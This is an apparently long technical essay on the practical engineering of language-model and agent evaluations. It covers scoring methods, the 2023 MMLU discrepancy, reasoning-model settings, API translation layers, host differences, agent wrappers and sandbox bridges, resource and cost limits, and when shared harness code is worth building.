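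Generation is usually the only method that works for both a closed chat model and an open base model. Biderman and colleagues warn that it adds variation from prompt formatting and answer extraction, and they cite research in which generated answers and probabilities gave conflicting results on multiple-choice tests. Worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem by showing a base model that it should answer with a letter. If the base model still scores near chance, the evaluator should try cloze before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

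### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, three implementations of MMLU scored answers differently and produced different results. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran on EleutherAI's harness, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code. Meta had adapted the implementation by MMLU's creators, which compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Stanford's HELM had the model generate a letter. EleutherAI's version from January 2023 compared the probabilities of whole answers, the letter together with its text.

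All three normally used five worked examples, and their prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether "Choices:" appeared before the options. Hugging Face ran eight models through each implementation, with these scores in percent:

| Model | Original code (letter probability) | HELM (generated letter) | EleutherAI, January 2023 (full-answer probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
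| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B came first in EleutherAI's version and third in the other two. LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower in EleutherAI's version. Hugging Face calls this a 30% difference, which is correct only as a percentage of the lower score. The three weakest models gained 6 to 10 points, so scoring full answers raised the scores of weak models and lowered those of strong ones, much as Gu and colleagues later found with cloze.

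The first two columns differ by at most 2.4 points. For these models, with five examples in the prompt, an evaluator who couldn't see probabilities could have used generated letters and gotten similar scores.

Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. The figures are now out of date, but that fix didn't make all published MMLU scores comparable. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting results from non-standard prompts. Researchers also disagree about how to calculate the final average. Biderman and colleagues count every question equally, as the official script does, and say that the choice can change a score by several points. Gu and colleagues give each of the 57 subjects equal weight and find that the choice makes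 little difference in practice.

### Reasoning models

Answer probabilities are a poor way to test a reasoning model, even when the evaluator can see them. If the harness measures the probability of "B" straight after "Answer:", the model can't reason before answering. Generating a reply lets it reason first, but many generation settings were chosen when replies were short.

The example configuration for GSM8K sets a stop string that ends the reply at the first blank line, which is fine for a base model that answers in one paragraph. If the returned text includes a reasoning model's reasoning, the same stop string may cut the reply off after the first paragraph. Some APIs don't accept a stop string. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI removed this option for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds that relied on it.

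The maximum reply length causes similar problems, as with gpt-oss-120B on GPQA Diamond. Raising the limit doesn't fully solve this. Epoch AI found that, in rare cases, a model repeats part of its reply until it reaches whatever limit is set.

The harness also has to remove a model's reasoning before it looks for an answer. Since July 2025, users of EleutherAI's harness have been able to specify the marker that ends the reasoning, and three of the back ends for open models can then strip the reasoning out. This setting belongs in the back end because the marker differs between models. But a reply that hits the length limit during the reasoning has no end marker. Depending on how the code handles this case, the scorer may receive nothing, or it may find a letter in the unfinished reasoning and count it as the answer. Evaluators can tell these cases apart from real mistakes if the log flags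 cut-off replies.

Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, with values such as "low" and "high". Kapoor and colleagues set it through LiteLLM, where "high" gave Anthropic's models a budget of 4,096 tokens. OpenAI doesn't disclose the budgets for its settings. Two models run at "high" may therefore have done very different amounts of computation, and nobody outside OpenAI can set the budgets to match.

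This affects one of the best-known results from their leaderboard. They ran three Claude models with no reasoning and at "high", and o4-mini at "low" and "high". In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. This is good evidence about these particular settings but weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because 4,096 tokens is a small budget compared with the 32,000 or more that gpt-oss-120B needs for multiple-choice questions.

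Reporting the tokens each model used is more informative than reporting the label, and Kapoor and colleagues publish both token counts and costs. Neither measures computation perfectly, because providers count tokens differently and prices change. The price of o3, for example, has fallen by 80% since its release.

### Translation layers

Either a separate library, such as LiteLLM, or the harness itself can translate messages into each company's format. Inspect's own model interface supports more than 20 providers, as well as models running on the user's machine.

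The easiest way to build such a layer is to use OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which almost every provider now accepts. Epoch AI notes that all the services offer an endpoint compatible with it. But a common format may leave out features that only one company offers. Anthropic's compatible endpoint, for example, supports only some of the features of Anthropic's own API. A benchmark run through that endpoint tests the model without the missing features, and readers can't tell this from the score.

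Epoch AI cites two developers' figures for how much the choice of API can matter. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, claims a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own APIs, and Epoch AI doesn't report repeating either test. Still, a large effect is plausible for agents. If a layer drops a model's reasoning from the conversation after each tool call, the model has to work out its plan again at every step. This can't happen with a single multiple-choice question because there are no later steps.

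Translation layers also have bugs. Kapoor and colleagues fixed many in LiteLLM, which at first didn't support GPT-5's reasoning. They also found that libraries can break when a new model doesn't fit a hard-coded pattern, so the newest models, which attract the most interest, are especially likely to cause this.

A layer can avoid the worst of this by allowing settings that only one provider supports. EleutherAI's harness, for instance, lets users pass extra arguments to a hosted model's API. This keeps the common part of the interface small and a developer's special features available. But the task file then no longer contains everything that affects the score, so anyone who publishes a result has to publish these arguments too.

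### The same model from different hosts

Several companies may host the same open model, and its score can depend on which one the evaluator uses. Epoch AI tested this on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss-120B at all three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It changed only the host and averaged four runs, fewer than the 8 to 32 that most evaluators use, to save money. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, paid for the runs on its platform.

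Scores differed between hosts for every model, though by different amounts. Small gaps could be chance. For a model that scores about 75%, four runs of 198 questions leave a standard error of up to 1.5 points from run-to-run variation alone, so two hosts could differ by 3 or 4 points without any real difference in service. The error logs are stronger evidence, because they show particular things going wrong:

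- Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- Others returned empty replies, or replies that broke off before the length limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request asked for more.
- A few replies took longer than the ten minutes Epoch AI allowed.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

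Because Epoch AI counted failed calls as wrong answers in this test, the scores are more useful for choosing a host than for judging a model. The Bedrock fault is harder to catch than a rejected request because it produces no error message. An evaluator who ran only the "high" setting would get a normal-looking score for the wrong setting. A quick check is to run two effort levels and see whether the token counts differ.

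Epoch AI also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench as both the agent and the simulated customer. Both roles used the same host, so a faulty host could lower the score through either one.

Hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, the newer model, than the established Qwen3. Early scores for a new open model may therefore be too low, and may rise as hosts fix their software even though the model hasn't changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers also replace a model's weights without notice, and that OpenRouter by default may serve versions with different quantizations (levels of numerical precision) under a single name.

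Results can still vary when evaluators run an open model on their own machines instead of using an outside host. EleutherAI notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, sometimes gives different output from Hugging Face's library. EleutherAI treats the Hugging Face library as the reference and supplies a script to compare the two. Gu and colleagues add that even the batch size or the type of graphics processor can change an answer when two options are almost equally likely. These effects are usually small compared with those of a missing effort setting or a reply cut off halfway.

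The developer's own API is the natural reference for a hosted model, since the developer knows how the model should run. But Epoch AI points out that this API often offers weaker data security guarantees than other hosts do. Evaluators with a private benchmark may not want to send their questions to the company whose model they are testing. They can instead use another host, after checking that it reproduces a known score on a public benchmark.

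## Running agents that were built in different ways

Chat models all take messages and return text, so a small amount of translation code can connect most of them to a harness. Agents have less in common. One may be a Python library, another a company's command-line program, and a third a research prototype that needs old versions of its libraries. An evaluator can rebuild the agent from the harness's own parts, wrap its existing code in a small function, or run the finished program in a sandbox and redirect its model calls. Rewriting less of the agent keeps the test closer to the version people use, but gives the harness less control.

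### Rebuilding the agent from the harness's parts

Inspect has a built-in agent loop called `react()`, which the UK AI Security Institute uses for the capture-the-flag exercise. Because the loop and tools are part of Inspect, the evaluator can rewrite the prompt, remove a tool or stop any command that runs longer than three minutes. Inspect logs every model call and command.

The drawback is that a rebuilt agent may not perform like the original. Someone who copies an agent from a research paper has to match its prompt, tool descriptions and method of shortening long outputs, and a mismatch in any of these could change the score. Outsiders may not know all of these details for a commercial product. Rebuilding works well for comparing models, which only requires the same scaffold around each, but it is a poor basis for claims about a named product.

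### Wrapping the agent in a function

Kapoor and colleagues require much less of an agent. In their harness, HAL (short for Holistic Agent Leaderboard), a scaffold needs only a Python function called `run`. It receives the tasks and returns a dictionary that pairs each task's identifier with the agent's answer. For an existing agent, the wrapper could be this short:

```python
def run(input, **kwargs):
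    answers = {}
    for task_id, task in input.items():
        answers[task_id] = existing_agent(task["instruction"], **kwargs)
    return answers
```

HAL doesn't restrict how `existing_agent` works, so the agent can plan, search the web or start other agents. The harness prepares the input, provides the machine, enforces any time limit in the benchmark and scores the answers. The harness can't remove one of the agent's tools or stop the agent after thirty model calls unless the agent has a setting for that.

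The dictionary of answers doesn't show how the agent found them, so HAL adds Weave, a monitoring tool that hooks into common model libraries. Weave records each model call with its parameters and token counts, and HAL groups the calls by task. If an agent called a model in a way Weave doesn't support, those calls would be missing from both the log and the cost figures.

An agent with a wrapper can run on many benchmarks, but connecting it to the harness in the first place can take work. Kapoor and colleagues found that many agents supported only particular models, so they added LiteLLM to them. They also modified scaffolds that failed silently. For example, if an agent hits a provider's rate limit, doesn't retry and reports no error, the harness marks its answer wrong, as if the agent had misunderstood the question.

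Their own "generalist" agent uses the same scaffold for different benchmarks, though it may need a few extra instructions for each one, such as the format of the answer. It plans every four steps, takes at most 200 steps, and has web search, a browser, Python, a command line, a file editor and access to a vision model.

UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes a similar route in Inspect for agents written in Python. The agent runs inside Inspect's process and sends its requests to a model named "inspect", and Inspect redirects them to the model under test. This lets the evaluator control and record the model calls. But the agent's tools can reach the host computer's files and network, so UK AISI warns against using this route with adversarial models.

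### Running the finished product

Claude Code and Codex are complete programs that normally call a model company's servers. Inspect's sandbox bridge runs such a program as it is and redirects the calls. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, an add-on package, supplies ready-made connections for both. With Claude Code, the customer-counting task would run like this:

1. Inspect starts the sandbox and, inside it, a small server called a proxy.
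2. Inspect launches Claude Code in its unattended mode with the task's instruction. A setting gives the proxy's address in place of Anthropic's.
3. Claude Code sends its first request to the proxy, with its own system prompt and list of tools.
4. The proxy relays the request to Inspect, outside the sandbox. Inspect calls the model under test, logs the exchange and returns the reply.
5. Claude Code runs the command that the model requested, adds the output to the conversation and sends the next request.
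6. When Claude Code exits, Inspect passes the messages it has collected to the scorer.

The sandbox doesn't need an internet connection for this, because the model calls go through Inspect. The evaluator can also run Claude Code with another company's model.

By default, the evaluator's settings override many of the program's own. For example, Claude Code makes background calls to a smaller model, but the bridge sends them to the model under test. The tested product then differs from the one customers use, and probably costs more to run, because the main model also does the smaller model's work. An evaluator can avoid this by mapping the smaller model's name to the actual smaller model. The log records which model name the program requested, so a reader can find the substitution afterwards.

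The bridge also discards the program's temperature, maximum reply length and reasoning effort, but keeps its system prompt, tools and stop strings. UK AISI reasons that a developer chose the discarded values for some other model, which makes sense when the evaluator has put a new model behind the program. When the program and the model come from the same company, those values are part of the product, and the evaluator should turn on the option that forwards them. In that case, the evaluator should also list the request header that switches on Anthropic's beta features, because the bridge otherwise drops it.

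Web search often runs on the model provider's servers, so an agent in a sandbox with no internet connection could still search the web through the provider. The bridge therefore withholds the provider's search tool unless the evaluator allows it, and logs a warning when it withholds the tool. The warning lets people reading the log distinguish a missing tool from an available one that the model didn't use.

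The program still controls its own loop, including what it keeps in the conversation and when it retries. Its commands run in the sandbox without passing through Inspect. The log normally shows the model's request for a command and the output that the program sent back, but it may not show commands that the program runs without a request from the model.

Codex shows how an agent's design can weaken the evaluator's control over tools. Evaluators can give a sandboxed agent extra tools that run outside the sandbox, such as a database search. Inspect runs such a tool only if the model requested that exact call, and only once per request. But with most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a JavaScript script that calls the tools. Inspect can match only the request to run the script, so it blocks every tool call the script makes. The evaluator can lift this restriction, but then any approval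 rule applies to the whole script rather than to each call.

According to Meridian Labs' *Claude Code*, the connection downloads the current stable version of Claude Code by default, so two runs a month apart may test different scaffolds under the same name. Evaluators can specify a version instead, and should report which one they used either way.

Harbor also runs finished products in sandboxes. Shi and colleagues report that it supported 22 agents in May 2026, each through a single integration that works for all benchmarks in Harbor's format.

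### Sandboxes and separate dependencies

A container has its own files and programs but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine has an operating system of its own, which isolates it better but makes it slower to start. Kapoor and colleagues let users choose between three levels:

| Level in HAL | Isolation | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Local | None | Writing and debugging an agent |
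| Docker | A container for each task | Repeatable tests at moderate scale |
| Azure | A virtual machine for each task, with a graphics processor if needed | Hundreds of tasks at once |

The `run` function is the same at each level, so a developer can debug an agent on a laptop and then move it to the cloud. For the upper two levels, HAL creates the container or machine, copies in the task's files, copies out the results and logs, and then deletes the container or machine. At the local level, nothing stops an agent from deleting the evaluator's files, or from reading the benchmark's answers if they are on the same disk. Local runs are therefore fine for finding bugs, but their scores shouldn't go into a results table.

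Inspect and Harbor offer similar choices. Inspect supports Docker and Kubernetes containers, among others, and UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists two add-ons for virtual machines. Harbor can also use sandboxes rented from hosting companies such as Daytona, Modal and E2B.

A sandbox can also keep the agent's software separate from the benchmark's. If a benchmark's scorer needs an old version of a statistics library and a new agent needs the latest one, installing the agent would replace the scorer's version, because a Python environment normally holds only one version of a library. The scorer might then crash, which is easy to notice, or round a number differently and mark correct answers wrong. HAL avoids this by running the agent in a different environment from the one that sets up the benchmark.

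Even with separation, the evaluator still has to choose which library versions the agent uses. Kapoor and colleagues warn that even minor library updates can subtly change an agent's behaviour, which is a good reason to freeze the versions. But model companies keep changing their interfaces, and an agent with frozen libraries may be unable to call a new model. The evaluator then has to either update the libraries and give up exact reproducibility, or patch the old ones by hand.

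The bridge makes separation harder, because Claude Code has to run in the same sandbox as the files it edits. If a benchmark has reference solutions, an evaluator could run them with and without the agent installed. A difference in the results would show that the installation had changed the test.

### Limits on steps, tokens and time

Inspect still scores an attempt that reaches a limit, but UK AISI's *Setting Limits* notes that such an attempt nearly always counts as incorrect. The same limit can give two agents very different chances of success, because scaffolds use up their allowance at different rates.

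Inspect's message limit, for example, counts the instructions, the model's replies and the result of each tool call. Suppose the limit is 30 and the conversation starts with two messages. A model that requests one command per reply adds two messages each time, so it gets 14 replies and 14 commands. A model that requests three commands per reply adds four messages each time, so it gets 7 replies but 21 commands. A turn limit, which counts only the model's replies, would favour the second model even more.

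Steps are harder to compare across scaffolds because each scaffold defines what counts as a step. A step can be one click in a browser or a whole Python program. When Kapoor and colleagues ran agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the browser agent could take up to 20 steps and their generalist agent up to 200. Interpreting either limit requires a description of what the agent can do in one step.

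The number of model calls a token limit allows depends on how tokens are counted, though such limits look more uniform. A typical scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call, so the model reads the early messages many times. For example, an agent's first request might be 2,000 tokens long. If each reply adds 500 tokens and each command's output adds 1,500, every request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. After *N* calls, the model has read 1,000 × *N* × (*N* + 1) tokens and written 500 × *N*. A limit of 500,000 tokens, counting input and output equally, covers 21 calls. Inspect also lets the evaluator count each input token as a tenth of a token, in which case the same limit covers 67 calls. If the limit applies only to output, it covers 1,000 calls.

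How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on how fast the company hosting the model runs it and how busy its servers are. Inspect can count "working time", which leaves out waits such as those caused by rate limits. This is fairer to a model on a busy server but less reliable for bridged agents. Inspect can't detect when a bridged agent is running its own commands, so it may undercount working time and let the attempt run far past its limit. UK AISI therefore recommends also setting a limit on clock time.

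The effect of reaching a limit can change between versions of a harness. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in Inspect 0.3.287 for agents in the sandbox bridge. When one of these agents reaches a limit that applies only to it, that agent now stops and the attempt continues. Before the fix, the whole attempt ended, so the harness would have skipped any later stages of the test.

### What a dollar buys

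A spending cap gives every agent the same amount of money, but that money buys fewer tokens from more expensive models. At the prices that Kapoor and colleagues list for September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens and GPT-5 cost $10. If input were free, a $1 cap would pay for about 13,000 output tokens from Opus and 100,000 from GPT-5.

Input tokens also cost money, and agents use far more of them than output tokens. The last column below applies the $1 cap to the imaginary agent from the token example, at full input prices.

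| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens for $1, ignoring input | Complete model calls for $1, including input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15.00 | $75.00 | 13,333 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10.00 | 100,000 | 25 |
| o3 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 125,000 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | 2,500,000 | 98 |

When the cost of input is included, Opus gets six calls and writes 3,000 tokens. Its disadvantage against GPT-5 shrinks from 7.5 times to about four times, but six calls are barely enough to look around a code repository. Including input can also change the order of the models. o3 has cheaper output than GPT-5 but more expensive input, so it can write more tokens per dollar but make fewer calls.

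Many companies charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored (cached), which lowers the cost of running agents that keep resending the same conversation. Inspect's price file has a separate entry for cached input. HAL's cost figures for SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, did not include the discount. A harness that used such figures to enforce a spending cap would stop agents before they had spent the full amount. Price cuts cause a different problem. After o3's price fell by 80%, a dollar bought five times as many tokens, so scores from before and after the cut come from attempts of very different lengths, even under the same cap.

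AlgoTune, a benchmark with a $1 cap, tests how much AI systems can speed up general-purpose numerical programs, according to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*. Its agent, AlgoTuner, repeatedly rewrites a reference program to make it faster while keeping the output correct, as *RL4RLA* (2026) explains. The researcher Florian Brand has criticised the cap, and the arithmetic above gives one reason to object to it. Another round of rewriting can always raise an AlgoTune score, so a cheap model gets extra chances to improve its program, whereas an agent on a pass-or-fail task gains nothing from money left over after it has found the fix.

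The cap is reasonable if readers treat the score as a measure of value for money, since people who pay for these models care what they get for a dollar, and a better model should need fewer rounds. A poor result for Opus under the cap would show only that it can't write fast code in a few calls. An evaluator could measure both value for money and the ability to write fast code by allowing a larger budget and recording the best program found after $1, $5 and $20. This works only if the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that is told it has $1 may plan differently from one that is told it has $20.

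Inspect applies a cost cap only if the evaluator has supplied prices for every model in the test. It checks the total cost when the agent calls a model, so a long final reply can exceed the cap.

### Conflicting instructions

A wrapped or bridged agent has its own prompt, and the benchmark adds another. Kapoor and colleagues found that the two conflict on AssistantBench. The benchmark's prompt instructs the agent to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, while the browser scaffold's prompt instructs the model to finish with some text and a "success" field, set to false if it has failed.

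Some models followed the scaffold's instruction. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4 had to find the smallest house with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms sold in Prince Edward Island during a certain period. On the last of its 20 steps, it set "success" to false and explained that it couldn't confirm the sale date of the best candidate. AssistantBench's scorer ignored the field and marked the explanation as a wrong answer, even though both prompts allowed the model to decline to answer. Cases like this lowered both accuracy and precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct).

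The wrapper is a good place to fix this. Before it returns the dictionary, it can replace the text with a blank whenever "success" is false. This can discard correct answers, because a model sometimes sets the field to false when it can't verify one detail. The evaluator has to decide whether such a response counts as an answer, then apply the same rule to every model.

AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this instruction belongs in the scaffold, because some models take it too literally. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, declined to answer some questions even after finding the right information. Other models seem to have ignored the instruction and benefited. When Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 review the logs, it flagged 67% of the failed attempts and 45% of the successful ones for breaking an instruction, for example by naming a bar as wheelchair-accessible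 without checking.

Moving the instruction to the scaffold would not solve the problem. A benchmark that reports precision partly tests when an agent declines to answer, so the comparison is unfair if only some agents are told that guessing is discouraged. It seems better to keep the instruction in the task, even though the scorer doesn't need it to recognise a correct answer, and to state how a wrong answer is scored compared with a blank one.

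Evaluators can catch many of these conflicts before a full run. The bridge and Weave both record the complete request that reaches the model, so evaluators can compare the two sets of instructions after a single trial attempt. A second trial, on a task the agent can't solve, would show whether the scorer recognises the agent's way of giving up.

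## The cost of shared code and of code written for one model

Adapters, wrappers and bridges take time to write, and someone who wants one score for one model may be better off without them. Whether shared code is worth writing depends mostly on how many benchmarks and agents it connects.

### Counting the integrations

A group that wants to run *n* agents on *m* benchmarks has to write *m* × *n* scripts if each pairing has its own code. If every agent and benchmark connects to the same interface, the group needs only one adapter for each, or *m* + *n* in total. Shi and colleagues use this argument to explain Harbor's design. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Running 22 agents on 80 benchmarks would take 1,760 separate scripts but only 102 adapters.

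An adapter usually costs more than a script, because it has to work with agents or benchmarks that its author has never seen. If a script costs 1 and an adapter costs *k*, shared code is cheaper when

*k*(*m* + *n*) < *mn*

This is the same as saying that *k* must be smaller than *mn*/(*m* + *n*), which the last column below shows.

| Benchmarks | Agents | Cost of separate scripts | Cost of shared code if *k* = 3 | Value of *k* at which the costs are equal |
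|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 309 | 2.9 |
| 54 | 4 | 216 | 174 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 22 | 1,760 | 306 | 17.3 |

At *k* = 3, scripts take much less work for three benchmarks and two agents, while shared code takes less for ten of each. The result in the third row is less obvious. The value in the last column is always lower than both the number of agents and the number of benchmarks, so a group with three agents can't save work by writing adapters at *k* = 3, even with thousands of benchmarks.

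The fourth row comes from the large comparison that Shi and colleagues ran themselves, which used four scaffolds on 54 benchmarks. For that study alone, shared code saved effort only if an adapter took less work than 3.7 scripts. The figure of 1,760 is much more favourable to Harbor, but it includes many pairings that people may never want to run.

HAL is an even clearer case. Kapoor and colleagues list nine benchmarks and ten scaffolds, but most scaffolds work on only one benchmark, so the study has 13 pairings. Writing one script for each pairing would have meant 13 scripts, fewer than the 19 adapters needed even at *k* = 1. Sharing helped more with the models. Nine models and ten scaffolds need up to 90 connections if each scaffold has its own code for each model, but only 19 if they all go through one library. The formula is useful only once the evaluator knows which two things need to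 be combined.

The calculation also changes for someone who joins an existing harness. A developer who connects a new agent to Harbor writes one integration and can then use all the benchmarks that others have converted. This takes less work than writing separate scripts if the developer wants to run more than *k* benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a similar saving of work. Epoch AI built its evaluation platform on Inspect and based its benchmark code on Inspect Evals, a collection that volunteers contribute to. Because the benchmarks are already in place, it can often publish results for a new model on the day of release.

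### What the count leaves out

The formula has no term for building the harness itself. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the system that manages HAL's virtual machines from scratch and call it a significant engineering project. Epoch AI also reports significant engineering investment, even though it started from an existing framework. Builders have to save enough work to make up for this initial work as well as the adapters, while later users avoid most of the initial work.

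The value of *k* also varies a lot between benchmarks. CompileBench, a set of 15 software-building tasks, needs no adapter because its developers maintain it in Harbor's format. SpreadsheetBench was much harder to convert. Its original scoring code needed Windows software, which Shi and colleagues replaced with LibreOffice, and they also corrected 11 errors in the evaluator. They give contributors instructions that let a coding agent do part of the conversion. This makes adapters less work to write, but coding agents do the same for one-off scripts, so it isn't clear whether *k* has gone up or down.

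Review adds to the work of making an adapter. An automated check covers the code style, documentation and reference solution. One to three trained reviewers then check the conversion, and the team lead approves it. Shi and colleagues trained five reviewers for this work and count more than 10,000 comments, or about 125 per adapter if there are 80 adapters. A private script normally gets no such review, which is one reason it takes less work and also a reason to trust its results less.

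A common interface doesn't reduce the work of checking the tasks. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index* describes Harbor-Index, a small set of difficult tasks from many benchmarks, and says that most of the effort went into telling hard tasks from broken ones. Fourteen people reviewed the candidates left after automatic filtering, which they would also have had to do if each benchmark had kept its own code.

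A harness needs maintenance for as long as people use it. When Harbor's task format gains a new field, a separate team updates the existing adapters, the tutorial and the instructions for the automatic reviewer. Some repairs depend on outsiders. Kapoor and colleagues waited months for a fix to a bug in Weave, their logging tool, despite direct contact with its engineers. Their results site, Princeton University's *HAL*, now has a notice that updates with new models are paused. Others can still run the open-source harness, but they must pay for new results themselves.

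A script that someone runs once and deletes needs no maintenance, but that advantage disappears if the group keeps using its scripts. With ten benchmarks and ten agents, a change to one agent's interface breaks ten scripts if each pairing has its own script, but only one adapter in a shared harness.

### Writing code and running models

Kapoor and colleagues, who built HAL, estimate that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before HAL, and that HAL cut the setup time from weeks to hours. They don't report a timed comparison. Running many virtual machines at once also shortens the wait for results, but it doesn't reduce the number of model calls.

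The bill for those calls can be large:

| | HAL | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 21,730 | About 318,000 |
| Total cost of running models | About $40,000 | More than $300,000 |
| Average cost per attempt | About $1.84 | At least $0.94 |

The Harbor study also used 226 billion tokens, or about 710,000 per attempt. Its average cost was lower, but the two studies used different tasks and models, so their costs don't show whether Harbor runs models more cheaply.

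If an engineer's time costs $4,000 a week and each benchmark takes a week to set up by hand, setting up HAL's nine benchmarks would cost $36,000, nearly as much as running the models. Testing nine newer models on the same benchmarks would mean paying for the model calls again, but not for most of the setup. The longer a harness stays in use, the larger the share of the total cost that comes from running models, which shared code does little to reduce.

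Shared code may increase total spending. It replaces *m* × *n* scripts with *m* + *n* adapters, but a full comparison still requires running every pairing. Once the adapters exist, running another pairing takes only one command, so people are likely to run more. Shi and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 54 benchmarks, three times each, and doubt that a study of this size would have been feasible with separate integrations.

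Running costs also limit how much evaluators can learn from a comparison. In HAL, the average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. They ran most other configurations only once, so they couldn't calculate confidence intervals. Better code would not have solved this problem, because each repeat needs new model calls.

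Model calls are part of the cost of writing an adapter. Harbor's contributors run the same agent on the original benchmark and the converted version, normally three times each, to see whether the scores agree. For CRustBench, with 100 tasks, that means 600 attempts before anyone has tested a new model. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a cheap model, for this check. For other expensive benchmarks they use only a sample of the tasks, which saves money but can miss errors in the rest.

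Evaluators can save more by running fewer tasks. Harbor-Index has 82 tasks, and one complete run costs between $4 and $293, depending on the model and scaffold. Finding mistakes early also saves money. Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 on TAU-bench runs before they found a fault in the scaffold that made the results unusable. The Harbor study ran each benchmark on 1% of its tasks, then on 10%, and then on the full selection. A small first run catches installation failures and missing logs at little cost, though it can miss a fault that affects only a few tasks.

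### When code for one model is better

Writing code for one model is often the fastest way to answer a single question. A programmer who wants to know whether a new model can count the customers in `/orders.csv` can call the model's API, run its commands in a container and read the answer file. This might take an hour, including time to look through the full conversation. Converting the task to a shared format would add work without making the answer more accurate.

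Developers of harnesses recognise this need for speed. Ai2 contrasts Harbor's process for adding a benchmark, which includes extra checks for tests intended for publication, with the shorter process in its own harness, olmo-eval, for tests during model development. The amount of checking should depend on who will rely on the result, so a script that only its author will use should need even less than shared code like olmo-eval.

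Direct code can also use a new feature as soon as the model company releases it. A shared harness may have to wait until its translation layer supports the feature, as happened with GPT-5's reasoning in LiteLLM. Kapoor and colleagues also list as a limitation of HAL that its agents still used OpenAI's older completions API instead of the newer Responses API. A developer who wants to test a feature of the newer API should probably call it directly, then move the test to a common harness once the harness supports it.

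Debugging is usually easier with fewer layers. If an agent in HAL returns no answer, the cause could be the model, the scaffold, LiteLLM, the container or the code that copies the results. With a short script, the programmer can print the exact request and reply, then check the few remaining steps. This advantage is smaller for long scripts that many people have edited, and a mature harness may have better logs than a single programmer would write.

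Companies have another reason to write their own tests. A shop with a customer-service agent needs to know whether a new prompt makes the agent issue refunds incorrectly. The test should use the shop's own prompt, tools and retry rules, along with a copy of its order database. Common settings would make the result less useful to the shop, since it doesn't need to know how another company's agent would perform under them. The shop does need to keep its test the same before and after it changes the prompt.

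Some research also needs access to the inside of a model. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally, to predict whether an answer is false. The request types in EleutherAI's harness don't return those numbers, and companies that host models generally don't reveal them, so the researcher has to choose an open model and write code that fits its internal structure. A shared harness can still supply parts of the experiment, such as the questions and the scoring.

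In all these uses, the question is about a particular system. Problems arise when someone wants to compare a second model, because a second script may have different limits and scoring rules, as in the earlier example with a branch for each model.

Separate scripts also repeat the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues had to make 11 corrections to the scoring code of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, before its own reference answers all passed. Everyone who uses the Harbor version gets those corrections. If ten groups had copied the original code into their own scripts, each would have had to find the errors itself, and a group that missed some would have published scores that the others could not reproduce.

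### Mixed designs

Many groups need a comparison and also need to treat some models differently. One compromise is to keep common defaults and require every exception to appear in the results. Suppose that model B's provider accepts only a temperature of 1.0, while the test normally uses 0.0:

```python
DEFAULTS = {"max_calls": 50, "temperature": 0.0}
OVERRIDES = {"model_b": {"temperature": 1.0}}

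def evaluate(name, task):
    changes = OVERRIDES.get(name, {})
    settings = DEFAULTS | changes
    passed = run(name, task, **settings)
    return {"model": name, "task": task, "passed": passed,
            "settings": settings, "overrides": changes}
```

The `|` operator combines the two sets of settings and uses the override where they differ. Model B gets the temperature it needs but keeps the limit of 50 calls. The result records the exception, so a results table can mark it. A new model with no entry in `OVERRIDES` runs with the defaults.

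Readers can see from a declared override what differed, but not how much it affected the score. The evaluator can get some idea by running model A at both temperatures. If its score hardly changes, the exception is less worrying, although model B could be more sensitive to temperature.

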